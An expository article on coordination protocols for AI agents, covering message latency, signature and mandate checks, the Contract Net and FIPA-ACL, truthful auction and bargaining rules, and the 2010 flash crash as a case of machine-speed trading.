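# Coordination protocols for AI agents: delay, message design and the risks of fast negotiation between machines

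## What a coordination protocol does and how delay is counted

A coordination protocol is a set of rules that specifies which messages programs may send one another, in what order, and what follows from each. Computer scientists have written such rules since about 1980, first to let machines share out work and later to let them trade and bargain. The subject grew in the 2020s, when companies began to build programs on large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and to let those programs place orders and delegate work with little human supervision.

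An agent is a program that chooses and takes actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. Many recent agents run a language model in a loop. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model receives a goal in words, writes a plan, acts through a tool such as a search engine, reads the result and plans again. Older agents, such as trading programs, follow fixed rules or formulas and are much faster.

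Suppose a map publisher needs aerial photographs of a town, and four companies sell them. The publisher's agent asks each supplier's agent for a price, picks an offer and places an order. The chosen supplier delivers the photographs as files, and the publisher pays. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019) use a similar purchase in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* to explain what a protocol must specify. A protocol needs roles (buyer and seller), messages (request, offer, accept, reject, deliver, pay) and the conditions under which each role may send each message. For example, the offer must be for the item requested, and the payment must match the price offered. A filter inside each agent can enforce these rules by recording what the agent has sent and received and blocking any outgoing message that the record does not justify.

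The protocol does not determine what price an agent quotes. Chopra and colleagues hold as a design principle that a protocol should not interfere with an agent's reasoning. Four suppliers' agents can therefore obey every rule and still all quote prices that are too high.

Messages also change what the parties owe each other. When the publisher's agent accepts an offer, it commits the publisher to pay by a certain date if the supplier delivers by a certain date. *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) treats a doctor's appointment in the same way. The patient's choice of a slot commits the patient, and the doctor's confirmation commits the doctor. A protocol therefore has to distinguish asking for a price from placing an order. The publisher can ask four suppliers for a price and owe nothing, but if its agent accepts four offers, the publisher has committed to buying the photographs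 from all four suppliers.

### Waiting for replies, and who is linked to whom

In a synchronous exchange, the sender waits until the other side responds, as on the telephone. In an asynchronous one, it sends the message and carries on, as with a letter. Chopra and colleagues favour asynchronous exchange for agents with different principals because it makes the agents less dependent on each other. They also assume very little about the network, which may lose messages or deliver them out of order.

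The drawback of this freedom is that messages can cross. In an example from *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025), the buyer may pay any time after sending the request and the seller may ship any time after receiving it, so the payment and the goods can cross in transit. The protocol still works because what an agent may send depends on the information it already has, not on a fixed order of messages. A duplicate message does no harm because it adds no information.

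Other messages that cross can conflict. A supplier's agent might raise its price just as the publisher's agent accepts the old one. Both agents have acted correctly on what they knew, so the protocol needs a rule for which message counts. For example, it can give each offer an expiry time and prevent the supplier from changing the offer before then.

The number of links also depends on their layout. In the photograph purchase, the publisher's agent has a link to each supplier's agent, and the suppliers' agents have none to each other. Engineers call this layout a hub, or star. With n agents, it needs n − 1 links. In a full mesh, every agent has a link to every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 links, counting each pair once. The publisher and its four suppliers need 4 links in a star and 10 in a full mesh. For 50 agents, the numbers are 49 and 1,225.

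A hub needs fewer links than a mesh but makes all the agents depend on the centre. Two outer agents can reach each other only through the centre, which takes two steps instead of the one a mesh would need, and if the centre fails, all the agents stop. The centre also spends time waiting. In the hub layout that *COOP²* (2026) studied, a leader sends a message to all its followers and waits for their responses before forming its plan.

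A mesh can be worth using when agents have to agree on something. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) tested groups of 4 to 100 agents, keeping the model, task and prompts the same and varying only who could talk to whom. Only the fully connected groups reached consensus consistently. But a buyer comparing prices does not want its suppliers to reach a consensus. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private information leaks between language-model agents, describes the full mesh as having the greatest potential for spreading information, and the publisher has good reason to keep its suppliers' quotes from spreading.

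### The delay of a chain

A hop is one message passed from one agent to another, with the work needed to answer it. Latency is the time between sending a message and having the response. When each hop has to wait for the one before it, the delay of the whole chain is a sum over its hops:

T = Σᵢ (cᵢ + sᵢ + mᵢ + vᵢ)

Here c is the time to open a connection, s the time to transmit the message, m the time the receiving agent's model takes to compute an answer, and v the time spent on checks, such as whether the message is genuine. In *The Cost of a Hop*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) timed parts of a hop separately by putting timestamps around the creation of a message, the connection and the sending.

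The connection term depends on whether the two agents have dealt with each other before. *The Cost of Saying Hello* (Varshney, 2026) measures it in round trips, each being the time for a message to go out and a reply to come back. An ordinary internet connection takes one round trip, and setting up encryption takes another. Agents new to each other then need one to three more to learn what the other can do. If a round trip takes 50 ms, connecting to a new supplier takes at least 150 ms before the publisher's agent asks for a price. With a supplier it already knows, the agent can keep the connection open and reuse what it learned, which reduces the term to almost zero. A slow counterpart delays every exchange, so a protocol with three exchanges takes three times as long as a protocol with one.

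A completed purchase takes five messages: request, offer, accept, deliver and pay. With illustrative figures of 50 ms for transport (connection and transmission together), 2 s for model time and 5 ms for checking, each hop takes 2.055 s and all five take about 10.3 s. If fixed rules with negligible computing time replace the language models, each hop takes 55 ms and the purchase takes about 0.28 s.

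The model accounts for 97% of the first total. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that the choice of protocol hardly mattered once a model ran inside the hop. Checking adds 25 ms in both versions, about 0.25% of the slower purchase and 9% of the faster one. A firm whose agents run on language models would therefore gain no noticeable speed by leaving the checks out, though a firm racing others with rule-based programs might be tempted to do so.

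If an employee of the publisher spends one minute checking the order before the agent accepts the offer, the purchase with language models takes about seven times as long as it did without the check, and the purchase without language models takes more than two hundred times as long.

Delays add up only when each hop has to wait for the one before it. The publisher's agent can send its requests to all four suppliers at once, because it doesn't need one supplier's price to ask the next. If the replies take 1.8, 2.1, 2.4 and 9.0 seconds, the agent waits 9.0 seconds for the slowest one, rather than the 15.3 seconds it would take to ask the suppliers one at a time. The computing bill is the same either way, since all four models still run.

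Asking more suppliers in parallel makes it likelier that one of them is slow. *The Tail at Scale*, an article on the engineering of Google's large web services, works through the arithmetic. Imagine a server that usually answers in 10 ms but takes a full second once in a hundred times. A request that needs one such server is slow 1% of the time. A request that needs answers from a hundred of them is fast only if all hundred are fast, which happens with probability 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. The other 63% of requests take more than a second, although every single server is as good as before. (The calculation assumes that servers are slow independently of one another.)

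The same article describes two remedies, though both work less well for buying the photographs. One is to stop waiting once enough answers have come in. Google's search systems occasionally do this, since any one missing server is unlikely to hold the best result. With four suppliers the risk is greater, and the slow one may well be the cheapest. The other remedy is to send a second copy of a late request to another machine and take whichever answer comes first. In one Google test, reading 1,000 values spread over 100 servers took 1,800 ms in the slowest one case in a thousand. Sending second copies after 10 ms cut that to 74 ms and added only 2% more requests. This works for questions, but an order sent twice buys the photographs twice unless the protocol treats both copies as the same order.

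### What can be checked about a message

Verifiability is how far someone other than the sender can check a message. It covers four things: who sent the message, what it said, whether the sender had the authority to send it, and whether what was promised was then done. Checking these four things involves quite different requirements.

The sender's identity is the easiest thing to verify. A supplier's agent signs its offer with a private key, a secret number that only it should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A third party has to vouch beforehand that the key belongs to the supplier, but it doesn't have to be present when the offer arrives. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes signed chains that let a receiver do the same offline check when several agents are involved, each acting for the one before. It also notes that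 a signature proves that the holder of a key signed, but not that any human understood or intended the specific action that resulted.

The same signature protects the content. If anyone alters the price on the way, the signature check fails. The publisher can also show the signed offer to a court a year later. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) aims to provide this kind of evidence, so that after an incident there is a record of exactly which bytes an agent released. Such a record does not show whether the content is true, since a supplier can sign a statement that it took the photographs last month when they are ten years old.

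Authority is harder to confirm because it can change. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says a third party should be able to confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has permission for the specific action. A message can carry some of this information. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends an access token, a digital pass that names both the user who delegated authority and the agent that acts. A principal can also sign a mandate, a record of what it has authorised an agent to do.

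But the publisher may have withdrawn the mandate an hour ago. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) formally defines a delegation as valid only between its start and end times, and only while nobody has revoked it. A signature made last week can't show whether the mandate has been revoked since, so the supplier's agent has to ask whoever keeps the current record and wait for the answer, or accept the risk that its information is out of date.

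A valid mandate may also fail to cover the order at hand. Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, stresses that neither proof of identity nor proof of delegation establishes that a concrete request is authorised. For example, the publisher might allow its agent to spend 5,000 euros in total, and the agent might send orders of 3,000 euros to two suppliers at the same time. Each order is within the limit, but together they exceed it, and neither supplier can see the other's order. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a single shared record that checks that the authority is still current and sets the amount aside before letting an order through. This prevents the overspending but adds a third party and a delay to every order.

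Performance takes longest, since nobody can check a delivery before it happens. Whoever goes first also takes a risk, because the supplier may keep the photographs after being paid, or the publisher may keep its money after receiving them. In computer science, a fair exchange is one in which each side ends up with what it expected or neither gains anything. Two parties cannot guarantee this on their own, a result that *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) credits to a 1999 paper by Pagnia and Gärtner.

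The simplest solution is a trusted third party that collects the files and the payment, checks both and passes them on. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) calls this foolproof but extremely costly, because every exchange must go through the third party. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol for exchanging digital signatures, in which the two sides deal with each other directly and call on the third party only if one cheats or crashes.

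The optimistic version saves work when all goes well, but if the files don't arrive, the publisher's agent must decide how long to wait before it complains. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, point out that on a network with no upper limit on delay, a slow partner can't be distinguished from one who has stopped. Any deadline will therefore sometimes cut off an honest supplier. The third party can also check only what the two sides have described precisely. A program can confirm that a file is an image in the right format, but checking that it is "sharp enough for a street map" would need a far more exact description or a person to look at it.

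The purchase in the illustrative case takes about ten seconds with language models and about a quarter of a second without them. Either is long enough to check a signature, and to query the mandate if the keeper of the record answers promptly, but not to judge the photographs or for an employee to notice the order and stop it. Some mistakes can be repaired afterwards. Pagnia and colleagues note that many payment systems can reverse a payment for some weeks, whereas nobody can take back a file that the buyer has copied. The history of machines dealing with machines, from the task auctions of 1980 to the agent markets of 2026, mainly bears on what the principals lose when an exchange runs faster than anyone can check it or step in.

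## Task auctions, agent languages and bargaining rules, 1980 to 2005

Early coordination protocols let computers share out work by auction. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described a network in which any computer with a task could invite the others to bid for it. The computer that hands out a task is its manager, and the one that carries it out is its contractor. These roles last only as long as the task. A contractor can also split its task into parts and invite bids for them, which makes it the manager of those parts.

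### The Contract Net step by step

Smith's example is a network that tracks vehicles over a wide area. Some of its computers have sensors but little processing power, and others have processing power but no sensors. In his sample messages, computer 25 needs sensor data and announces the task to the whole network. The announcement has four parts: a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding (a bidder must have a sensor and be in area A), what a bid should contain, and a deadline. Computer 42 sends a bid that gives its position and its three sensors. Computer 25 replies with an award that names the two sensors computer 42 should use. When the work is done, computer 42 sends a report with the results.

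Managers and contractors both choose whom to work with. A sensor computer that receives announcements from several managers bids to the nearest one, while each manager picks the set of bidders that best covers its area. The system doesn't need a central scheduler to track where everything is, and a single failure can't stop all the negotiations. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can announce the task again.

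Suppose ten contractors can do a task and all of them bid. The manager sends 10 announcements, receives 10 bids, sends one award and receives one report, which makes 22 messages. If the network can carry one announcement to everybody at once, the total falls to 13. A later version by the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002), an association of companies and universities, added a rejection for each losing bidder. Without broadcasting, the nine rejections raise the total from 22 to 31. With n bidders, there are n announcements, n bids, n replies and one result, or 3n + 1 messages, which is 301 for a hundred bidders.

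Smith had left out the rejections on purpose because he expected them to increase traffic greatly. In his version, a losing bidder receives no reply and can only infer that it has probably lost once the deadline passes. Whether nine extra messages are worth sending depends on how much harm that wait does. A company holding a survey aircraft free for a possible order, for example, would want a rejection so that it could use the aircraft for other work.

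With more bidders, the delay grows much more slowly than the number of messages. Announcements can travel in parallel, and so can bids, so the chain is four messages long whether there are ten bidders or a hundred. The manager does have more work, because it has more bids to compare.

### What a bidding deadline gains and loses

Without a deadline, a manager that waits for every reply may wait forever, because one of the contractors may have crashed. A deadline limits the wait but excludes late bids. If the map publisher's agent sets a deadline of three seconds, it no longer waits nine seconds for the slowest of its four suppliers. If that supplier was 50 euros cheaper, the publisher pays 50 euros more to save six seconds.

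FIPA required the manager to reject late proposals automatically. Smith was less strict, since the worst result of a late bid was a less suitable contractor. He also let the manager award the contract before the deadline, as soon as a satisfactory bid came in. This shortens the average negotiation, but a contractor can win by bidding before a better one does.

When a deadline passes without any bids, the manager cannot tell whether the contractors are all busy, rank other tasks higher, or fail to meet the conditions. Announcing the task again makes sense only in the first two cases. Smith therefore let the manager request an immediate answer, in which a contractor could reply that it was busy, that it was ineligible, or that it ranked another task higher. For a heavily loaded network, he reversed the procedure so that idle computers announced their availability and managers with waiting tasks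 sent them awards directly.

Bids in the Contract Net are binding, and a contractor may have several open at once, so it can win more work than it can do promptly. The publisher's agent in the earlier example had a similar problem when it could place two orders that together exceeded its spending limit. Smith considered letting contractors refuse awards, but this would have required at least one more message per contract. He also considered allowing only one open bid at a time, but this would have left computers idle until each deadline passed. He tentatively chose to let awards queue up.

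In Reid Smith's contract net of 1980, all the computers were working on the same problem, so none gained by misleading another. An agent acting for a company, however, might bid for many tasks and then carry out only the most profitable ones. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed an extension for such cases, which lets a contractor withdraw by paying a penalty fixed beforehand.

### KQML and FIPA-ACL

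The Contract Net specifies the order of the messages but leaves most of their content to whoever builds the system. That is enough when one team writes all the programs, but if a publisher and its suppliers buy their agents from different companies, the agents also need a common language.

The first widely used agent language was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which came out of a US Defense Department research programme around 1990. A KQML message begins with a performative, a word that names the act the message performs, such as telling, asking or subscribing. The idea comes from the philosophy of language, where "speech acts" are utterances that do something as well as describe something. For example, a person who says "I promise" has made a promise. KQML soon split into dialects, and agents from different projects could not interpret one another's messages.

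FIPA wanted a single standard. FIPA (1996) issued its first call for proposals in October 1996 and planned to write the specifications within the following year. Its agent communication language, FIPA-ACL, kept the general form of KQML. The library of performatives that FIPA (2002) later adopted as a standard contains 22 acts, among them "inform", "request", "propose" and "cfp", short for call for proposals. One of its sample messages asks for an offer to sell 50 boxes of plums. In the same format, the publisher's agent could ask for 20 aerial photographs at a price below 500 euros:

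```
(cfp
  :sender (agent-identifier :name publisher)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name supplier1))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name supplier1)
       (sell photograph 20))
      (any ?x (and (= (price photograph) ?x) (< ?x 500))))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology aerial-survey
  :protocol fipa-contract-net
  :conversation-id order17
  :reply-by 20021203T170000000Z)
```

The first word is the performative. The sender and receiver fields work like those of an email. The content field holds the requested action (sell 20 photographs) and a condition on the price, which the supplier is to fill in. The language field gives the notation of the content, and the ontology field gives the vocabulary, so that both agents use "photograph" and "price" in the same sense. The protocol field identifies the exchange as a Contract Net auction. The conversation identifier distinguishes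 this order from others between the same two agents, and the last field gives the deadline, 17:00 on 3 December 2002.

An agent can handle a message's outer fields without understanding the content. It can tell that the message is a call for proposals, who sent it and when a reply is due. If the agent does not know the vocabulary, it replies with the performative "not-understood" and gives the reason. FIPA required every agent to support only this one of the 22 acts, so two agents could both comply with the library and share no other act.

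### Messages defined by belief

To prevent new dialects, FIPA tried to give each performative one exact meaning, and it did so in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions. Agent i may inform agent j of a statement p only if three things hold. Agent i believes p, it intends that j should come to believe p, and it does not already think that j has a view on whether p is true. The library puts the conditions on belief in symbols:

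B<sub>i</sub> p ∧ ¬B<sub>i</sub>(Bif<sub>j</sub> p ∨ Uif<sub>j</sub> p)

Here B<sub>i</sub> p means that i believes p. Bif<sub>j</sub> p means that j believes either p or not p, and Uif<sub>j</sub> p means that j thinks one of these is more likely but isn't sure. The intended effect is B<sub>j</sub> p, that j believes p, although FIPA noted that this depends on how much j trusts the sender.

The approach was older than FIPA. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) define "request" in a way that follows work by Cohen and Perrault from 1979. The speaker must believe that the hearer can do the thing, believe that the hearer believes so too, and want it done. This is quite a sensible account of ordinary, cooperative conversation between people.

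The requirement that an agent believe what it states suits trade less well. Suppose the supplier's agent informs the publisher's agent that 400 euros is the lowest price it can accept, although its instructions allow it to accept 350. This breaks the definition of "inform", but the publisher's agent sees a well-formed message and cannot tell that the statement is false. In a footnote to the act "confirm", FIPA concedes that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, and puts such cases outside the scope of the specification.

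Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, turned this into a general test of whether an independent observer could determine if an agent conforms to the definition. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, restated the argument by treating the rule that a sender must believe its message as a specification, which the sending program either meets or fails to meet. Programmers can prove that a program meets a specification, but only if the specification is about things the program contains, such as the values of its variables. Nobody knew how to work out from a program's variables and instructions what it believed or intended in FIPA's sense, so even an observer with the complete code could easily check a message's format but could not check its meaning.

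Munindar Singh, a computer scientist who later worked with Chopra on the protocol languages described earlier, made the same objection on practical grounds in 1998. Finding the word "raining" in a part of a program's memory labelled "beliefs" would not reliably show that the program believes it is raining. Most useful programs have no such part, and two programs with identical entries there may still behave differently. If the only evidence is what the designer says, any designer can claim to comply.

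*Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming* credits the belief-based definitions with staying neutral about how an agent works inside, but agrees with Wooldridge and Singh that this makes conformance impossible to check in general. The definitions can also guide a team that writes all the agents in a system and wants them to be honest with one another. France Télécom had developed Arcol, the model for FIPA's language, for programs that converse with a human user, where it is reasonable to demand sincerity and helpfulness. The definitions become a problem when agents work for different principals, and those were the agents that most needed a standard.

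### Two ways to make meaning checkable

Wooldridge kept the idea that a sender must know what it asserts, but defined knowledge in terms of the program's states. Under his definition, a program knows p if p is true in every possible state of the whole system in which that program has the same values in memory and is at the same position in its code. Suppose the system sets a supplier's stock counter to 20 only when 20 photographs are ready. Whenever the counter is at 20, the supplier's program knows that 20 photographs are ready, and someone with the code can prove it. Wooldridge built a small demonstration language on this basis. It had four performatives, including one for committing to an action and one for promising to refrain from it, neither of which FIPA offered.

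This defines what "knows" means, but an inspector needs the code for the proof. The inspector also needs a model of the other programs, because what one program knows depends on the states that the whole system can reach. A team can do this for its own system, but a publisher can hardly expect it of four competing suppliers. Wooldridge's language was also synchronous, so a slow supplier would hold up the publisher's agent every time.

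Singh proposed to define messages by the public commitments they create. An offer then commits the supplier to provide the photographs at the stated price if the publisher accepts in time, whatever the supplier's agent believed when it made the offer. Auctions work in the same way, since the winning bidder for a painting owes the price even if she didn't mean to buy it. Singh suggested similar rules for a group of buyers and sellers. For example, a seller must answer requests for a price, honour its quote if the buyer replies within a set period, and quote the same price to every buyer during that period. A buyer that accepts must pay.

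An observer can check whether agents follow such rules from their messages and what happens afterwards, without seeing anyone's code, so suppliers can keep their trade secrets. The publisher can tell whether a supplier honoured its quote, but it needs to see other buyers' quotes to tell whether the supplier charged everyone the same. It also can't tell from a commitment whether 400 euros was the supplier's lowest price. Singh's definition drops that question, which seems better for most purchases because a publisher can enforce an offer in court but can do very little with a supplier's beliefs.

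### Why FIPA-ACL did not catch on in business

FIPA had 56 members in June 2002. In 2005 it became a standards committee of the IEEE, the engineers' association. By then, most users of its languages were in universities and research projects. Companies that wanted their computers to exchange orders mostly used web services, which send documents in an agreed format over the web.

The main reason was probably that most companies did not yet need FIPA's language. A company in 2002 generally exchanged orders with partners it already knew, so the two could agree on a format for invoices and write ordinary programs to handle it. Few firms had software that could negotiate with a stranger's software, or would have trusted it to do so.

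Using an agent language also took a lot of work and gave firms little assurance. Besides the performatives, two firms had to agree on a notation for the content and a vocabulary for their trade, and even then no test could show that the other firm's agents used the performatives correctly. FIPA's Contract Net standard expressly left out the effects of cancelling an action, messages that cross, and exchanges that end unexpectedly, all of which a business would want settled before letting a program sign contracts.

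The dispute over beliefs may have mattered less in practice than in the research literature, because programmers could use "inform" and "propose" as labels and ignore the logic behind them. Later protocols for language-model agents, such as A2A (2025), similarly defined message formats and task states without any theory of belief.

### Rules under which honesty pays

Even a perfect record of commitments does not make a supplier quote its true lowest price. In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin assumed that each agent would serve only its own principal and would lie if it gained by lying. The companies that build agents could still agree beforehand on rules of interaction under which an agent does best by telling the truth.

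In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed an auction rule that shows how this can work. Suppose the four suppliers' costs for the photographs are 300, 340, 400 and 450 euros. If the lowest quote wins and the publisher pays that quote, the cheapest supplier would make no profit by quoting 300. It should quote slightly less than 340, but it has to guess its rivals' costs to do so. Under Vickrey's rule the lowest quote still wins, but the publisher pays the second-lowest quote. The cheapest supplier quotes 300, wins, and receives 340.

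The supplier with a cost of 300 euros cannot do better than to quote that cost. A quote of 320 would bring the same 340 euros, because the rival's quote sets the payment. A quote of 350 would lose the order and the profit of 40 euros. Quoting below cost does not help either. If the supplier with a cost of 340 quoted 290, it would win, receive 300 and lose 40 euros on the job. Since the best quote does not depend on what the others do, an agent has no reason to misstate its cost and needs no model of its rivals, which saves computing time.

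Rosenschein and Zlotkin also studied agents that have letters to deliver and can swap them before setting out, so that two of them don't drive to the same street. An agent may gain by hiding one of its letters or inventing an extra one. Whether such lies help the agent depends on how the delivery distances add up and on what deals the rules allow. In some settings, letting the agents agree on a lottery over who delivers everything removes the incentive to hide letters. No single rule makes honesty the best strategy in every setting, so the designer must know what kind of problem the agents will face.

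The second-price rule also has weaknesses. The two cheapest suppliers could agree that the one with a cost of 340 will quote 399, which raises the payment by 59 euros for them to share. The publisher could cheat by inventing a quote of 301 and paying that instead of 340. Signed quotes help against fake quotes if the winner can see the quote that set its price and check that it came from a real supplier, but they don't prevent collusion, because the quote of 399 does come from a real supplier.

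### Taking turns to make offers

An auction needs several sellers. When only one supplier has the photographs, it and the publisher have to bargain. If the photographs are worth 500 euros to the publisher and cost the supplier 300, the two have 200 euros to divide. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed bargaining in which two sides take turns proposing a division. The side that receives a proposal either accepts it or refuses and makes the next one, and this can go on forever.

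Waiting reduces the value of a gain. The discount factor d is the share of its value that a gain keeps if the agreement comes one round later. With d = 0.9, a gain of 100 euros in the next round is worth 90 euros now.

Rubinstein allowed only plans that each side would still want to follow at every point of the bargaining, including points it never expects to reach. Economists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Without this requirement, almost any division could result. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, shows that if each side firmly expects a certain division and refuses anything less, neither gains by changing its own plan alone. But some of these refusals are empty threats. Suppose the supplier insists on 140 of the 200 euros and the publisher offers 135. If the supplier refuses and gets 140 in the next round, that is worth only 126 euros today, so it would do better to accept.

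Under that condition the result follows in a few lines. Let x be the share of the total that the proposer gets. If the responder refuses, it becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth dx now. It will therefore accept dx and refuse anything less. The proposer has no reason to offer more, so it keeps the rest:

x = 1 − dx, and hence x = 1/(1 + d)

This assumes that a proposer always gets the same share. To prove it, let M be the largest share a proposer can get in any such equilibrium and m the smallest. A responder can get at most M in the next round, so it will accept anything above dM now. The proposer is therefore sure of at least 1 − dM, so m ≥ 1 − dM. A responder can also get at least m in the next round, so it refuses anything below dm now. The proposer can therefore get at most 1 − dm, so M ≤ 1 − dm. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives M − m ≤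 d(M − m). Since d is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

With d = 0.9 the first proposer gets 52.6% of the total, or 105.26 of the 200 euros. With d = 0.99 it gets 50.3%, or 100.50 euros. The responder accepts the first offer in both cases, so the negotiation takes two messages.

In theory, faster offers remove the advantage of going first, because less value is lost between rounds and d moves closer to 1. Suppose a deal loses 10% of its value per day. If a round takes a day, going first is worth an extra 2.6% of the total. If ten rounds fit into a day, the extra is about 0.3%. At the earlier illustrative speed of about two seconds per message, two language-model agents need about four seconds for a round, and the extra falls to roughly a millionth of the total.

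The more patient side keeps its advantage even when bargaining is fast. If the proposer's discount factor is d₁ and the responder's is d₂, the proposer's share is (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). A patient proposer with a discount factor of 0.99 gets 91.7% against an impatient responder with 0.9. If the impatient side proposes first, the patient side still gets 90.8%. As rounds get shorter, both figures approach about 91.3%. A publisher that needs its photographs by tonight would therefore get a poor deal at any speed if the supplier knew it was in a hurry.

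### What the result assumes

One condition is full information, meaning that each side knows how much there is to divide and how impatient the other is. In reality, the publisher does not know that the photographs cost the supplier 300 euros. The supplier may then refuse an offer to show that its costs are high, and bargaining can drag on even when both sides are sensible.

Rubinstein also makes assumptions about the parties' preferences, which Rasmusen (2001) lists: they prefer a larger share to a smaller one, they prefer to receive it sooner, and their choice between one amount now and another amount a round later does not depend on the date. A printing deadline violates the last assumption, since a day's delay hardly matters until the day the presses start.

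Strict turns matter even more when one agent is faster than the other. Ray also treats a version in which chance picks the proposer in each round. Let the publisher's agent make the offer with probability q in every round, and let V be the share it can expect before anyone knows who will propose. The supplier's agent, when it responds, accepts d(1 − V), and the publisher's agent, when it responds, accepts dV. Then

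V = q(1 − d(1 − V)) + (1 − q)dV, which simplifies to V = q

An agent that makes three quarters of the offers can expect three quarters of the gain, however close d is to 1. If a faster agent can seize the next turn, speed gives it a large advantage, and the reassuring result about the first mover no longer applies.

The derivation also assumes that each side can reason without limit, working out what the other would do in every later round and expecting the other to do the same. A program that has the formula can apply it, but one that doesn't may treat the first offer as a sign of what is fair, or accept it because it came first. Experiments with language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 found an advantage for the first proposal, though in markets with different rules.

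Finally, the result holds only for two parties. Suppose a third agent, such as one acting for the aircraft's owner, must also agree, and the party that refuses an offer makes the next one. If all three follow plans that ignore the past, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + 2d), which again approaches an equal share as offers speed up. But Ray reproduces an argument by Herrero and Shaked that plans that depend on the past can support very different outcomes, even one party taking everything. The others accept because anyone who wrongly refuses gets nothing afterwards, and a party that rightly refuses an improper offer gets the whole amount in the next round. With n parties this works if d is greater than 1/(n − 1), which is impossible for two parties because d would have to exceed 1. For three parties d only has to exceed one half, and faster offers make that easier to satisfy.

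## Electronic markets at machine speed and the brakes fitted to them, 2005 to 2022

Stock and futures exchanges use a simpler protocol than bargaining by turns. A trader sends an order with a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. The exchange's computer matches the order with one already waiting on the other side or, if none fits, adds it to a list called the order book. Orders with better prices trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. Because the exchange handles messages one at a time as they arrive, a trader can gain by being faster than a rival without offering a better price.

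Programs took over much of this trading in the 2000s and 2010s. In six years of figures from the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2019), the share of trades between two people fell and the share between two programs rose. Many of the fastest programs buy and sell all day and hold very little at any time. They often act as market makers, which offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference, called the spread.

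### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the US futures regulator (CFTC) and stock market regulator (SEC), reconstructs what happened. Markets had been falling all day, partly over European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

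The company left the sale to a program that sold 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes, while an earlier one of the same size by the company had taken more than five hours.

Fast traders were among the first buyers, but they intended to sell again almost at once, and soon they were mostly selling to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but increased their holdings by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, said the large order needed buyers who would hold the contracts for longer.

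This extra volume also made the fund company's program sell faster, because the program sold 9% of the previous minute's volume. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sold 900 in the next. If fast traders then traded contracts among themselves until the volume reached 30,000, the program sold 2,700, even though no new buyers wanted to keep the contracts. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, argues that this feedback probably increased the sale's effect on the price.

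By 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. Duffy (2010), chairman of the futures exchange company CME Group, told the US Senate that the price then fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts.

That fall set off an automatic pause in trading. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how CME's computer interrupts this chain. If carrying out the triggered orders would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 points, the computer stops matching orders for five seconds, though traders can still enter, change or cancel them. The exchange then sets a single price through an auction like the one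 that opens the day, and returns to continuous trading.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied, began to rise, and by 3:08 was almost back where it had been before the drop. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving buyers time to enter orders. In testimony, CME Group added that shares, which had no such brake, kept falling after the futures had stopped. The comparison supports the claim, but stock trading also differed in that it was spread over many exchanges and many firms' programs had shut themselves down because prices were moving strangely.

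Each of these shutdowns may have protected the firm that made it, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some of the remaining orders were stub quotes, such as an offer to buy at one cent, which market makers had posted only because they were required to quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

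### The dispute over the cause

CME Group objected to the regulators' focus on the fund company. It calculated that the company accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and that the company sold more than half of its order while prices were rising. The second point agrees with the regulators' count that the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

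The 5% figure is less informative than it looks, because many of the other sales only moved contracts from one short-term holder to another. The more important number is how far sales by traders who wanted to get out exceeded purchases by traders who meant to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues put that gap at 33,944 contracts during the fall, close to what the program had sold. CME also had an interest in the matter, since it ran the market where the company traded.

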